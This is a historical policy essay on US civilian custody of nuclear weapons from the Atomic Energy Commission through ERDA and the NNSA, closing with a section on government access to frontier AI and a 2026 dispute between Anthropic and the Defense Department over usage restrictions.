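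While the Commission had custody, a separate organisation had to release the weapon. Locks did not restore that civilian check, because the codes could stay entirely within the military. Wiesner told Kennedy that any level of command could hold them. An attack on Washington could leave the weapons useless if the codes were held only there, but if a senior commander held them, the locks would restrain his subordinates and not him. Kennedy's order of June 1962 did not specify who should hold the codes. Wiesner assured him that in an emergency the president could give them to the American custodians in the field, which would return control of the weapons to where it had been before the locks.

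## Whether civilian custody constrained war planning and use

Until engineers fitted coded locks to the bombs, the Commission's custody of them was the main physical obstacle to an unauthorised atomic attack. Forrestal had complained in 1948 that civilian custody would slow the forces down in a war. Lilienthal had hoped it would give civilians a say in how many bombs the country made and what it did with them. Neither was entirely right, and custody affected war plans, readiness, the size of the arsenal and the use of the bombs in quite different ways.

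### The early war plans

The Army Air Forces had no plan for atomic war before 1947. That summer, according to Wainstein and colleagues, air planners picked 49 targets in the Soviet Union's industrial areas and oil industry and calculated that destroying them would take 100 explosions. They might lose up to half their bombers on the way, so they asked for 200 bombs, at a time when the Commission had about 13.

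In January 1948 the Joint Chiefs approved a smaller requirement of 53 bombs, each with a yield of 20 kilotons. Under a plan for a war starting in 1951, the Air Force would use them against the 20 most vital targets. It would send 83 aircraft carrying bombs, each hidden among ten other bombers, and the planners expected a bomb to have a 70 to 80 per cent chance of reaching its target. The country had nearly enough bombs for this by the end of June 1948. The Office of the Secretary of Defense history lists 50 nuclear components at that date, while Wainstein and colleagues give 56 weapons.

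HARROW, the Air Force's plan for a war that might start at any moment, was more modest. Its planners thought they could deliver 30 bombs by day 30, and later aimed for 50 by day 46. They had only two assembly teams, and each needed 24 to 36 hours per bomb. Working without a break, the two teams would have needed 15 to 22½ days to assemble 30 bombs.

General George Kenney, then head of the Strategic Air Command, thought a single aircraft might need up to five days to take off with a bomb, and a full group up to 30 days to attack. He wanted a simpler bomb, a stockpile of 200, more assembly teams, and Air Force control of the stockpile. Only the last required a change of custody. The Air Force trained more teams over the next year while the Commission still held every bomb.

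According to the Cold War historian David Holloway, war planners did not expect atomic bombing to stop the Soviet armies from overrunning western Europe. They expected the Allies to retreat to Britain and North Africa and then have to win the continent back in campaigns like those of 1944 and 1945.

Truman was not sure he wanted to rely on the bomb at all. On 6 May 1948, the day after the Joint Chiefs briefed him on their emergency plans, he asked for an alternative that used only conventional weapons. He said that an international agreement might outlaw atomic bombs, and that the American people might not allow their use for "aggressive purposes". But according to the Office of the Secretary of Defense history, Forrestal told the Joint Chiefs on 28 July, a week after Truman had heard both sides of the custody dispute, to give the atomic plan top priority and the conventional one low priority.

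### The evaluation of February 1950

In April 1949, the day after General Vandenberg briefed him on the Strategic Air Command's plans, Truman asked for an evaluation of how likely the bombers were to reach their targets and what the bombing would achieve. The Joint Chiefs did not formally assign the evaluation to the new Weapons Systems Evaluation Group until September, and they excluded the effect of bombing on Soviet military strength and will to fight. When the group reported in February 1950, it could therefore answer only part of what Truman had asked.

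They examined OFFTACKLE, an emergency plan that the Joint Chiefs were then considering. The Air Force would send 370 medium bombers, mostly from Britain, and 54 heavy bombers from American territory. It would drop most of the atomic bombs in the first 30 days and finish within three months.

The evaluators concluded that the Air Force could not carry out the whole offensive, which included a large conventional part, because it lacked supplies and would lose too many bombers. They thought the atomic part was possible if Soviet air defences were not much better than assumed. The Air Force would also have to secure overseas bases, use nearly all the military's transport aircraft, and stockpile fuel near the fighting. The evaluators warned that American intelligence on Soviet targets was seriously inadequate.

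None of the conditions that Wainstein and colleagues list concerned custody. By then military technicians were already maintaining the stockpile, and transferring custody to the military would not have provided bases in Britain or better maps of the Soviet Union.

Planners suffered less from civilian custody than from not knowing whether a president would let them use the bomb. In October 1953 Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told the National Security Council that the forces had to prepare for four kinds of war: all-out or limited, and nuclear or conventional. He said this was very expensive. On 30 October Eisenhower approved NSC 162/2, a policy paper that let the Joint Chiefs plan on using nuclear weapons whenever it made military sense, but he kept the final decision for himself. The Commission had still held about 99 per cent of the stockpile in the summer of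 1953, so Eisenhower eased the planners' main difficulty before settling who had custody.

### Where the delays came from

Secrecy did slow preparations. At the end of 1947, only 20 of the 30 crews in the Strategic Air Command's atomic unit had clearance for atomic work. Wainstein and colleagues blame tight civilian control for much of the military's ignorance of atomic matters. But the same study describes extreme secrecy in 1945 and 1946, when the Army held the bombs, and officers later kept secrets from one another without the Commission's involvement. In December 1951, General LeMay and General Lauris Norstad discussed giving some stockpile figures to Eisenhower, then NATO's supreme commander, so that he could judge how useful atomic attacks on an advancing Soviet army would be, but they decided against it.

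The other causes of delay were mostly practical. The figures below come from Wainstein and colleagues, and the last column is a judgement based on them.

| Cause of delay | Estimate or result | Would military custody have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Assembling bombs | January 1948: about 30 days for 20 bombs | Partly, because teams could have practised more |
| Too few crews and aircraft | January 1949: 90 crews and 124 modified aircraft, when the Joint Chiefs wanted 175 and 225 | Very little |
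| Moving bombers to Europe | Summer 1948: three weeks for three groups, without atomic bombs | No |
| Sending orders | September 1950 exercise: 4 hours 44 minutes for an average message | No |
| Getting nuclear material to Europe | May 1953 exercise: most of 39½ hours | Yes, if the forces had stored it in Europe |

The May 1953 exercise is the best evidence for Forrestal's argument. NATO's commanders were testing how they would use atomic bombs to support their troops, and 39½ hours passed between the start of the simulated war and the first simulated bomb. They spent most of that time waiting for nuclear material. The Commission's paperwork probably accounted for little of the wait, even if its order took much longer than the promised twelve minutes, because capsules stored in the United States had to cross the Atlantic no matter who guarded them.

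But custody was one reason the capsules were so far away. Lilienthal had admitted in 1948 that the Commission could not keep custody at overseas bases, so the capsules stayed in the United States while it held them. Forrestal was therefore right about forward storage, but he was less convincing about the first years of the stockpile, when the armed forces would have needed weeks to use the bombs even if they had owned them all.

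### The size of the arsenal

The arsenal was small in 1947 because the plants that made the bombs were in poor condition, not because of civilian custody. Many scientists and technicians had left after the war, and when the Commission took over, only one of the three plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, was in full operation. According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense history, the Commission needed more than a year to get the plants back to their wartime output.

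In December 1947 the Joint Chiefs set a requirement of 400 bombs by January 1953, based on expected deliveries of uranium ore and planned production. The country had 832 weapons by June 1952, and the Commission held all but nine of them.

In November 1949 Lilienthal told Truman that atomic weapons had taken only one-fortieth of military spending since 1945. Even so, the civilian agency meant to restrain the military had increased the stockpile from 13 weapons to 169 in the two years to June 1949, and it added nearly a thousand more over the next four years.

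The arsenal's growth changed custody more than the reverse. The Office of the Secretary of Defense history argues that the Commission's monopoly on custody would have ended even without the Korean War, because the Commission lacked the staff and facilities to look after a large stockpile spread across the world.

### Berlin, 1948

On 27 June 1948, three days after the Berlin blockade began, the United States decided to send three groups of B-29 bombers to Europe. None of the aircraft carried atomic bombs or was able to. The 509th Bombardment Group, the unit trained for atomic attack, had 11 fully qualified crews and could perhaps have assembled 12 to 15 more. It had no target folders, the files that crews study before a mission. Its officers thought they would be lucky to drop 30 bombs in 30 days.

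A month into the Berlin blockade, Truman refused to transfer the stockpile to the military. According to Wellerstein (2025), he ended the meeting on custody by saying, "This is no time to be juggling an atom bomb around." In September, James Webb told Lilienthal that Forrestal was pressing Truman hard to decide that the United States would use atomic bombs. Truman said only that he would use them if he had to.

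Because the Commission held the bombs, no commander could move one to Europe on his own initiative during the Berlin crisis, whether to threaten the Soviet Union or to prepare an attack. This was a safeguard, but there is little sign that anyone wanted to get around it. The crisis is a poor test of what custody prevented, because the President was reluctant and the Air Force could barely mount an attack.

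### Korea and the statement of 30 November 1950

On 11 May 1950, six weeks before the Korean War, Truman said publicly that he would order the use of the atomic bomb again if necessary, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Truman Would Authorise Use Of Atomic Bomb Again If Necessary* (1950). But on 27 July, with American troops in retreat, he said he was not considering using it in Korea, according to the Greymouth Evening Star's *Truman And The Atom Bomb* (1950).

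On 30 November, after China had intervened, Truman told reporters that he would take whatever steps the military situation required. Asked whether that included the atomic bomb, he replied, "That includes every weapon that we have." According to the transcript from the Truman Library (1950), he added that there had always been active consideration of its use, but that he did not want to see it used because it killed innocent men, women and children. When reporters asked about targets, he said the military would have to decide, and that the commander in the field "will have charge of the use of the weapons ...".

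The field commander was General MacArthur. Later that day the White House issued a correction saying that "by law, only the President can authorize the use of the atom bomb" and that he had not done so. If he did, the field commander would have charge only of the "tactical delivery" of the weapon.

No statute said this. *The President and the Bomb* calls the claim incorrect and suggests it may have come from a stretched reading of the custody provisions in the Atomic Energy Act. A contemporary newspaper report, *Truman's Statement Clarified*, supports that guess. In it, an official spokesman insists that the decision to use the bombs would not be left to MacArthur, and mentions that the law placed them in the Commission's custody.

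The White House statement was nearly correct factually. The armed forces had nonnuclear assemblies overseas but no capsules to put in them. Under the Act, only the President could order the Commission to deliver any, so MacArthur could not have used an atomic bomb unless Truman first ordered the capsules delivered. After Truman delivered nine complete bombs to the Air Force the following spring, custody no longer supported the claim, and the President's sole authority over those nine depended on policy and obedience. Officials still repeated the sentence. A 1952 staff study in FRUS (1952), the State Department's published record of foreign policy, quotes it as the President's own.

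### Allies, generals and the bomb in Korea

Truman's remarks alarmed the British. The Oregon Statesman (1950) reported that Prime Minister Clement Attlee told a cheering House of Commons that night that he would go to Washington, and that Britain wanted the fullest consultation before any decision to use the bomb in Korea. In the talks that followed, the Americans refused to accept any general limit on their right to use the bomb. They promised to inform Britain of a decision, and not to launch an atomic attack from British bases without British permission.

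That second promise gave Attlee a significant check, because OFFTACKLE assigned about 86 per cent of its targets to medium bombers, most of them based in Britain. The Commission had to deliver bombs when the President ordered it to, but the British government could refuse the use of its bases. Anthony Eden, the British Foreign Secretary, visited Washington in early 1953 and asked for a similar veto over attacks from anywhere in the world. Eisenhower's administration confirmed the promise about British bases but refused the wider veto.

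In an April 1951 study, the staff of the National Security Council tried to set out how a president should get advice before using atomic weapons. They thought the question of using the bomb could hardly arise in practice unless the Joint Chiefs first judged it militarily useful. The President would then hear from the secretaries of State and Defense and the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission. The Joint Chiefs rejected the study because they thought it would restrict the President's authority and their own. Wainstein and colleagues found no sign that anyone took it further.

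The military case for using the bomb in Korea was weak. In September and October 1951, American forces held an exercise called HUDSON HARBOR to test whether they could use atomic bombs to support ground troops. They concluded that delivering a bomb took too long and that the theatre commander needed his own supply. Nine complete bombs had been on Guam since late June. The Strategic Air Command was also reluctant to use bombers and a modest stockpile on battlefield targets when it might soon need them against the Soviet Union.

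In May 1953 Eisenhower's National Security Council agreed that, if the United States had to widen the Korean War, the best plan would rely on atomic weapons. On 20 June Eisenhower approved moving nuclear components to Guam and the carriers, and the fighting ended with an armistice on 27 July. Truman in 1951 and Eisenhower in 1953 therefore both loosened custody while seriously considering using the bomb. Eisenhower's timing may have been partly a coincidence, since the Joint Chiefs had asked for a general policy on overseas storage. But the timing suggests that presidents tended to adjust custody to suit their intentions, and that custody did little to restrain them.

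### The years after 1953

Civilian custody does not seem to have been the main reason for restraint. If it had been, the risk of use should have risen as the Commission gave the weapons up, but no president used one as the military's share of the stockpile rose from about 1 per cent in 1953 to 68 per cent in 1959 and 100 per cent in 1967.

Eisenhower's advisers discussed using atomic weapons when French forces were losing at Dien Bien Phu, in Vietnam, in 1954, and again in two crises over islands that the Chinese Nationalists held near the mainland. In March 1955 Eisenhower said publicly that he saw no reason not to use such weapons on strictly military targets, just as one would use a bullet. In the second island crisis, in 1958, the Air Force had prepared to attack Chinese airfields with atomic bombs, but Eisenhower insisted that the first response be conventional. By then the armed forces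 held more than half the stockpile.

The absence of a nuclear attack after civilian custody ended is good evidence that the United States could avoid nuclear war without it. It is weaker evidence that custody had been useless before, because much else had changed. The Soviet Union could now retaliate, which gave presidents a new reason for caution. It is also a poor measure of how close the country came to nuclear war. Predelegation, for example, increased the number of people who might have started one, but no emergency arose that would have led them to do so.

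### Four explanations

Historians and political scientists have explained the American record differently. *Rethinking the Bomb (2019)*, an essay on nuclear weapons and American strategy, argues that neither theory nor history has explained it very well, and that the moral stakes make it hard to tell scholarship from advocacy. Each of the four accounts below explains part of the record.

Alex Wellerstein gives custody the most credit as a constraint. On his website, The President and the Bomb, he argues that the military could not use weapons it did not possess, so Truman controlled their use in practice well before NSC-30 formally gave him that control. Truman's private remarks support the view that he wanted this arrangement because he distrusted the military's attitude to the bomb. This argument fits 1947 to 1950 well. It is less good at explaining why Truman, if he was relying on custody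 to prevent the bombs' use, handed nine of them to an Air Force general in April 1951, when the Korean War was going badly.

The political scientist Peter Feaver focuses more on the bargain between civilians and officers. His *Guarding the Guardians* (1992) starts from a dilemma. Leaders want nuclear weapons that always work when they order an attack and never go off when they have not, but precautions against weapons going off without an order tend to make them less likely to work when an order comes. Under what Feaver calls assertive control, civilians build checks into the daily handling of the weapons and accept some loss of readiness. Under delegative control, they set general rules and trust officers to follow them. Civilian custody was assertive, the transfers of the 1950s shifted control towards delegation, and the coded locks shifted it back.

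Feaver's scheme describes the whole period better than any account of Truman's feelings could. But under it we would expect officers to want more freedom and civilians to resist. In April 1951, however, the Commission offered more capsules and the Joint Chiefs refused them. The scheme also doesn't easily explain the 1957 arrangement, under which a base commander, acting for the Commission, was responsible for restricting his own access to the bombs.

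In "The Origins of Overkill" (1983), an article based on declassified military records, David Alan Rosenberg argues that presidents gave only general guidance and left targeting to the military, and that officers kept finding more targets, which then justified more weapons. In remarks published by the Naval History and Heritage Command, he treats 1945 to 1960 as a single period in which the West relied increasingly on nuclear weapons.

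Wainstein and colleagues provide a good deal of support for Rosenberg's argument. Air Force intelligence proposed the targets, committees of officers reviewed them and the Joint Chiefs approved them. The Commission had no part in this. After the Navy and the overseas commands acquired atomic weapons, as many as four commanders were planning to attack the same target, and the Joint Chiefs kept putting off deciding which of them should do it. Civilians held the bombs during this planning, but their custody did not affect it. The argument does not explain why none of these plans led to an attack. Officers still needed a president to start the war, however large they made the plan.

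In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that leaders came to regard the use of nuclear weapons as wrong in itself, and that this held them back even when the weapons might have been useful. Her best evidence comes from people who disliked this taboo. In March 1953, Eisenhower and his Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, agreed that they would somehow have to destroy it, which suggests that it was constraining them.

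Unlike civilian custody, the taboo can explain restraint after the Commission had lost custody of the weapons. It is less convincing for Korea, when the norm was only five years old and leaders had plenty of other reasons to hold back, including scarce bombs, poor targets and worried allies. It is also hard to reconcile with Eisenhower's behaviour, because he let the military plan on using nuclear weapons and gave some commanders permission in advance, although he never used one.

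### Custody or Truman's aversion

Truman disliked the atomic bomb, and for most of his presidency he kept it in civilian custody, so either his dislike or the custody arrangement could explain why he did not use it in those years. The most useful evidence on the effect of custody comes from the periods when he still disliked the bomb but the military held some of the weapons.

The military held atomic bombs in wartime twice under Truman, and both times the President's wishes and the obedience of his officers were enough to control their use. In August 1945 the Army held every bomb, and Truman stopped the atomic attacks with an order that Groves obeyed. From the summer of 1951 until Truman left office in January 1953, the Air Force had nine complete bombs on Guam, within reach of the Korean War, and did not use them even though the United States was not winning. The second case is limited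 evidence, though, because Truman had picked the officer responsible and nine bombs are easier to keep track of than hundreds.

In their accounts of the custody dispute, neither Wainstein and colleagues nor the Office of the Secretary of Defense history describes an officer who wanted to use a bomb without permission and could not get one, or a president who wanted to attack and was delayed by the Commission. Records of either would strengthen the case that custody constrained use. When Truman released the nine bombs in 1951, he had made up his mind before the Commission's chairman reached his office.

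Custody could also have discouraged officers from proposing to use the bomb by making it too troublesome to obtain. Evidence of this would be in the planning papers on Korea from the second half of 1950, when the forces had no complete bombs. If officers dropped the idea because they would have had to ask the Commission for the capsules, then custody restrained them without the Commission having to act. HUDSON HARBOR and the Strategic Air Command's worries about its stockpile suggest more ordinary reasons: the bombs were scarce, they took too long to deliver, and the forces might need them for a bigger war.

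## The end of the Atomic Energy Commission and what stayed civilian

Congress abolished the Commission in 1974, less than eight years after its custody of finished weapons ended. The main reason was that the Commission both promoted nuclear power and decided whether nuclear power stations were safe. Custody of the stockpile was no longer at issue, but Congress still had to decide who would design and make the weapons.

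### Promoter and regulator

After the Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies, the Commission was supposed to help the new industry grow while also licensing its reactors and setting their safety rules. In 1963 it moved its regulators to a separate location, and in 1973 it asked Congress to separate the two jobs by law.

The weapons programme had a similar conflict of interest. Unusually large numbers of sheep died near the Nevada test site after atomic tests in the spring of 1953. The Commission, which ran the tests, also investigated the deaths. According to *The United States Nuclear Weapon Program* (Anders, Holl and colleagues, 1983), a draft Department of Energy history, the Commission's scientists knew that the future of testing inside the country might depend on their findings. They concluded that fallout had not killed the sheep, and the Commission publicly "glossed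 over" the disagreement among scientists.

By the early 1970s the Commission had lost much of its standing with Congress and the public. The energy crisis gave Congress a second reason to act. Federal energy research was scattered among several agencies, and the Commission had the laboratories and technical staff to form the core of a single agency.

Chet Holifield, who had told the House in 1960 that civilian control was eroding, sponsored the 1974 bill that abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency that was supposed to exercise that control. *Enrolled Bill H.R. 11510* (1974), a memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget to President Gerald Ford, lists him first among the bill's sponsors. Ford signed the bill on 11 October 1974.

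### The split of 1974

In the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, Congress divided the Commission in two. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing civilian reactors. The Energy Research and Development Administration, or ERDA, took almost everything else, including the weapons laboratories and factories.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept the old Commission's form, with five members serving staggered five-year terms. By law the President may remove them for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, the same grounds as in 1946. Weapons went to an agency led by a single Administrator, and the Act listed no grounds for removing him.

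Congress was stricter about keeping military officers out of the top post. The Administrator had to come "from civilian life", and no one could take the job within two years of active duty as a regular officer. A serving general or admiral still ran the Division of Military Application, but the Administrator appointed him and could dismiss him. Officers on loan to ERDA took no orders from their own services about their work there.

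The Act did not change the President's existing powers, including the power to order weapons delivered to the armed forces. It also left the conflict of interest in the weapons programme largely in place, because the new regulators could license some of ERDA's demonstration reactors and waste stores but not its weapons plants. The agency that made warheads therefore continued to judge the safety of its own plants. In 1988 Congress set up the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent agency to advise the Energy Department on safety at these sites, but did not give it the power to license them.

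### The study of moving weapons work to the Pentagon

ERDA's main purpose was to develop new sources of energy, and some in Congress doubted that such an agency should also make nuclear weapons. Section 307(b) of the Act therefore gave the Administrator and the Secretary of Defense a year to study whether the Defense Department or another agency should take over the military work. The transfer under study included the laboratories and factories, whereas Forrestal had asked only for finished bombs in 1948.

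The study compared nine alternatives, which an appendix by ERDA (1976) sorts into four groups:

| Alternatives | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | ERDA keeps both management and funding. Under the second, the Defense Department also reports ERDA's costs to Congress with those of its own weapon systems. |
| 3 and 4 | ERDA keeps management, and the Defense Department pays part of the cost. |
| 5, 6 and 7 | The Defense Department manages and pays for parts of the weapon programme. |
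| 8 and 9 | Another federal agency takes over management, funding or both. |

Supporters of a transfer argued that it would put defence work in one department and leave ERDA to concentrate on energy. They also pointed out that ERDA paid for the warheads, so the Defense Department's budget did not show the full cost of a new missile or bomb.

ERDA's nuclear energy staff countered that the factories would be hard to divide, because none of the plants in their production complex served only the military. The government had stopped enriching uranium for weapons in 1964, and its three enrichment plants now served power stations almost entirely. The reactors at Savannah River, in South Carolina, still served mainly the weapons programme, but they also produced plutonium-238 for spacecraft and heart pacemakers. If the Pentagon took such sites, the staff expected it to use them inefficiently at first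 and both agencies to end up building duplicates.

These objections came from people whose own divisions stood to lose the plants. They were convincing about uranium enrichment, where military work had become a small part of the total, but less so about Savannah River. The staff also thought that better accounting would partly answer the complaint about hidden costs. Having the Defense Department pay ERDA for new weapons material would answer it more fully, without moving any plants.

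The naval reactor programme was already an example of joint management. One person had run both ERDA's side and the Navy's since the programme began, and ERDA counted more than 1,300 reactor-years of operation without a reactor accident. A similar arrangement had made civilian custody of bombs nearly meaningless in 1957, when base commanders became the Commission's custodians, but in the reactor programme the two sides mostly needed to cooperate.

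Ford sent the finished study to Congress on 12 May 1976. He accepted the joint recommendation of the Administrator and the Secretary of Defense that ERDA keep managing and funding the work (Ford, 1976). The Defense Department would list ERDA's costs for each new nuclear weapon separately in its reports to Congress. This arrangement was close to the second alternative.

Anders and colleagues say that a compelling reason for the decision was that the weapons laboratories also did important energy research. They do not mention civilian control as a reason, though in 1946 it had been a main argument for the law that took Los Alamos away from the Army.

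### From ERDA to the National Nuclear Security Administration

Ford had agreed that the government should review the arrangement after two or three years, but ERDA did not last that long. President Jimmy Carter asked Congress for a cabinet department for energy, and the Department of Energy opened on 1 October 1977. The department took over the whole weapons programme and put it under an assistant secretary. According to Anders and colleagues, only one congressman asked whether the programme belonged in a civilian energy agency.

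Worries about security at the weapons sites led to the next reorganisation. In 1999 Congress passed a law creating the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which began work in 2000. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2024) describes it as "semi-autonomous". It is part of the Energy Department, but the law limits the authority of the Secretary of Energy and the department's staff over its affairs. Its head is an under secretary whom the Senate must confirm.

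Lilienthal had wanted the Commission to question military requirements before the President approved them. The U.S. Code's *National Nuclear Security Administration* instead directs the agency to fulfil the Defense Department's requirements for nuclear weapons "to the maximum extent possible", while also protecting the environment and meeting other obligations.

Officials have continued to argue over where the NNSA belongs. Around 2009 the White House budget office planned to consider moving it to the Pentagon. Lobsenz's *Key Senators Protest NNSA Move* reports that the Democratic chairmen and senior Republicans of three committees objected that the agency needed repair, not military control. In 2018 the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed a bill to reduce the energy secretary's power over the agency. PBS's *Defense bill would curb cabinet control of nuclear agency* reports that NNSA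 staff had complained to the committee about delays while the Energy Department's lawyers and other officials reviewed their work.

### The two committees of 1946

Congress abolished the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in 1977 and divided its work among other committees. The Act of 1974 had already required ERDA to inform the "appropriate congressional committees" without naming the Joint Committee.

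The Armed Services committees now authorise the NNSA's spending, while the appropriations subcommittees for energy and water decide how much money it receives. Their figures can differ widely. For fiscal year 2027, the agency requested $32.80 billion. The House Armed Services Committee approved almost exactly that sum, but the House Appropriations Committee approved only $27.07 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026). Between 15 April and 13 May 2026, NNSA officials testified at five hearings before four committees.

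A drawback of splitting the work among several committees is that none now sees the whole programme as the Joint Committee did. But the Joint Committee, much like the Commission, had promoted the programme as well as overseeing it. McMahon had used it to press for more bombs and for the hydrogen bomb. Now one committee can at least refuse to fund what another wants.

The Military Liaison Committee lasted until 1986, when Congress replaced it with the Nuclear Weapons Council, a joint body through which the two departments coordinate their nuclear weapons work (Congressional Research Service, 2024). Its members include the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, the commander of Strategic Command, senior civilians from the Pentagon and the head of the NNSA. The Pentagon's under secretary for acquisition chairs the Council.

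The Council prepares the annual recommendation to the President on the size and make-up of the stockpile. It also approves the main steps in developing and retiring warheads, and reviews the NNSA's budget request before the White House budget office receives it.

This nearly reverses the 1946 arrangement, in which a civilian commission made the decisions and a military committee could object and appeal. The Defense Department holds most of the seats on the Council, and the civilian agency that makes the warheads holds one. Several of the Defense Department's members are civilians, so this is not military rule, but they represent the department that wants the weapons.

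### Who does what today

The Defense Department states what warheads it needs and builds and operates the missiles, aircraft and submarines that carry them. The NNSA designs, produces and maintains the warheads at eight sites, which contractors run under its supervision. Three of the sites are laboratories, among them Los Alamos. The five powers that "civilian control" could mean in 1947 are now divided as follows:

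| Power | 1947 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Owning the fissile material for weapons | The Commission | The Energy Department |
| Designing and making weapons | The Commission | The NNSA and its contractors |
| Setting how many are made | The President | The President, advised by the Nuclear Weapons Council; Congress also sets production targets |
| Holding the weapons | The Commission | Mainly the armed forces |
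| Ordering their use | The President | The President |

The military does not have complete custody. Warheads return to the NNSA for major repairs and dismantling, and the agency has its own office for transporting them. The Congressional Research Service also lists storing and securing undeployed warheads among the NNSA's duties, although the armed forces keep many of those warheads at their own bases.

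Congress has taken a larger part in production decisions, which the Act of 1946 left to the President. It has directed the NNSA to develop the capacity to make 80 pits (the plutonium cores of warheads) a year, as close to 2030 as possible. A House bill of 2026 would raise the target to at least 180 a year by 2050.

The laboratories' judgement has also become more important since the United States stopped explosive testing in 1992, because nobody can now settle a doubt about a warhead by setting one off. Each year the directors of the three weapons laboratories report on whether the warheads remain safe and reliable, and the commander of Strategic Command makes a separate assessment. The secretaries of Energy and Defense pass these reports to the President. Bradbury had argued in 1948 that the people who improved the weapons should also look after them. The military won custody, but it still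 relies on the laboratories' assessment of whether the weapons will work.

### Cuts, production and a proposal to leave the Energy Department

In February 2025, during government-wide staff cuts, the Energy Department dismissed a number of NNSA employees, then reversed most of the dismissals within days. That autumn a long government shutdown put about 1,400 of the agency's federal staff on unpaid leave. In December Congress passed a defence act that protected NNSA workers from the Department of Government Efficiency, the office behind the cuts. The act also authorised nearly $26 billion for the agency, the highest limit it had been given, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Trump signs NDAA that authorizes $26 billion in NNSA funding* (2025).

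The agency's budget request for 2027 would pay for 1,992 federal staff. Because these staff supervise a large contractor workforce, losing even a few hundred of them could weaken civilian oversight of the weapons sites without any change in the law.

Brandon Williams, who runs the NNSA, wants it to concentrate on weapons production. In April, Williams (2026) told a House subcommittee that the agency would no longer be defined solely by scientific care of the existing stockpile and would deliver weapons quickly to meet the Defense Department's present and future requirements. In an August interview with Salem (2026), he called the scientific work after the Cold War essential, but said it had come "at the expense of production". Williams embraces the role of weapons producer, whereas Lilienthal in 1949 resisted the Pentagon's view that the Commission was merely that.

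In *President Trump should secure America’s nuclear future*, former officials Miller and Rose (2026) propose separating the agency from the Energy Department and having it report directly to the President. They point out that 76 per cent of the department's 2027 budget request is for defence, while public debate about it focuses mostly on energy and the environment. They blame the present structure for bureaucratic delay and confused accountability. They also want the congressional subcommittees that fund the Pentagon to fund the agency.

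They are right that the weapons programme has to compete for a secretary's attention, but they wrongly describe the Commission and ERDA as agencies whose only mission was the nuclear arsenal. The Commission also promoted and regulated civilian nuclear power, and Congress created ERDA to develop every kind of energy.

Miller and Rose say that the change "would not weaken civilian control". The agency would remain under a civilian president, and removing a layer of officials could make it easier to see who was responsible for a failure. But the change would also make the agency more purely a supplier of weapons. None of the provisions that the Congressional Research Service listed in July 2026 from the two pending defence bills would move the agency, though one in the Senate bill would give its administrator more authority to approve construction projects.

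### What a commission could do that a department cannot

When the commissioners split over the hydrogen bomb in 1949, Truman received both sides' arguments, and the law gave him no power to dismiss a commissioner for disagreeing with him. An NNSA administrator who opposed a new weapon would normally take the objection to the Secretary of Energy, and the President could dismiss them both. The department would probably send the President a single recommendation, so he might never learn that its experts were divided.

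Because commissioners served staggered terms, a new president also had to work with some whom his predecessor had chosen, whereas a single administrator usually leaves with the president who appointed him.

The law protects commissioners from dismissal less in practice than its text suggests. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, without citing any of the three grounds for removal in the Act of 1974. Such protection is also of limited use to commissioners who lack information, and in 1949 the Pentagon withheld information from the members of the Atomic Energy Commission.

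One clear advantage of a cabinet department is that the Secretary of Energy has the rank the Commission's chairman lacked in 1950, when Acheson left the Commission out of a major policy review. But the Secretary also has power grids, oil reserves and scientific research to look after, and the official who knows most about the weapons is a subordinate.

The Commission had lost much of its value as a civilian check before 1974. Its members still had the same protection against dismissal as in 1949, but after 1955 they seldom used it to challenge the military.

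## Who controls frontier AI, and proposals drawn from the atomic model

The US government owns every American nuclear weapon, whichever agency has custody of it, but it does not own frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Private companies build these models and keep their weights, the file of learned numbers that makes up a trained model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

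As of December 2026, the government has to bargain with AI companies for access to their models. A June 2026 executive order created a voluntary 30-day procedure for companies to give the government access to new models before release. The order did not require companies to get a licence, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, but AI executives reportedly believe that officials expect early access anyway.

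### Anthropic's two conditions

The most serious dispute over access has been between Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of how it began.

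American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Its terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets on their own. At first the Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security risk. It cleared Anthropic for top secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company.

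That autumn the two sides began discussing a wider deployment of Claude, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but wanted assurances on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet conduct autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance. On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract, so Anthropic was now asking for an exception to a general rule.

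Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would exclude it from defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second as essential.

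Amodei refused on 26 February. He accepted that the department, not private companies, made military decisions, but said some uses were beyond what the technology could do safely.

### The supply-chain designation

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation. He accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military", and he forbade military contractors to do any business with the company, even business unrelated to defence.

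Both agencies that now do the Atomic Energy Commission's main work complied. The next day, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to use Claude. The National Nuclear Security Administration told its teams to pause work that relied on Claude.

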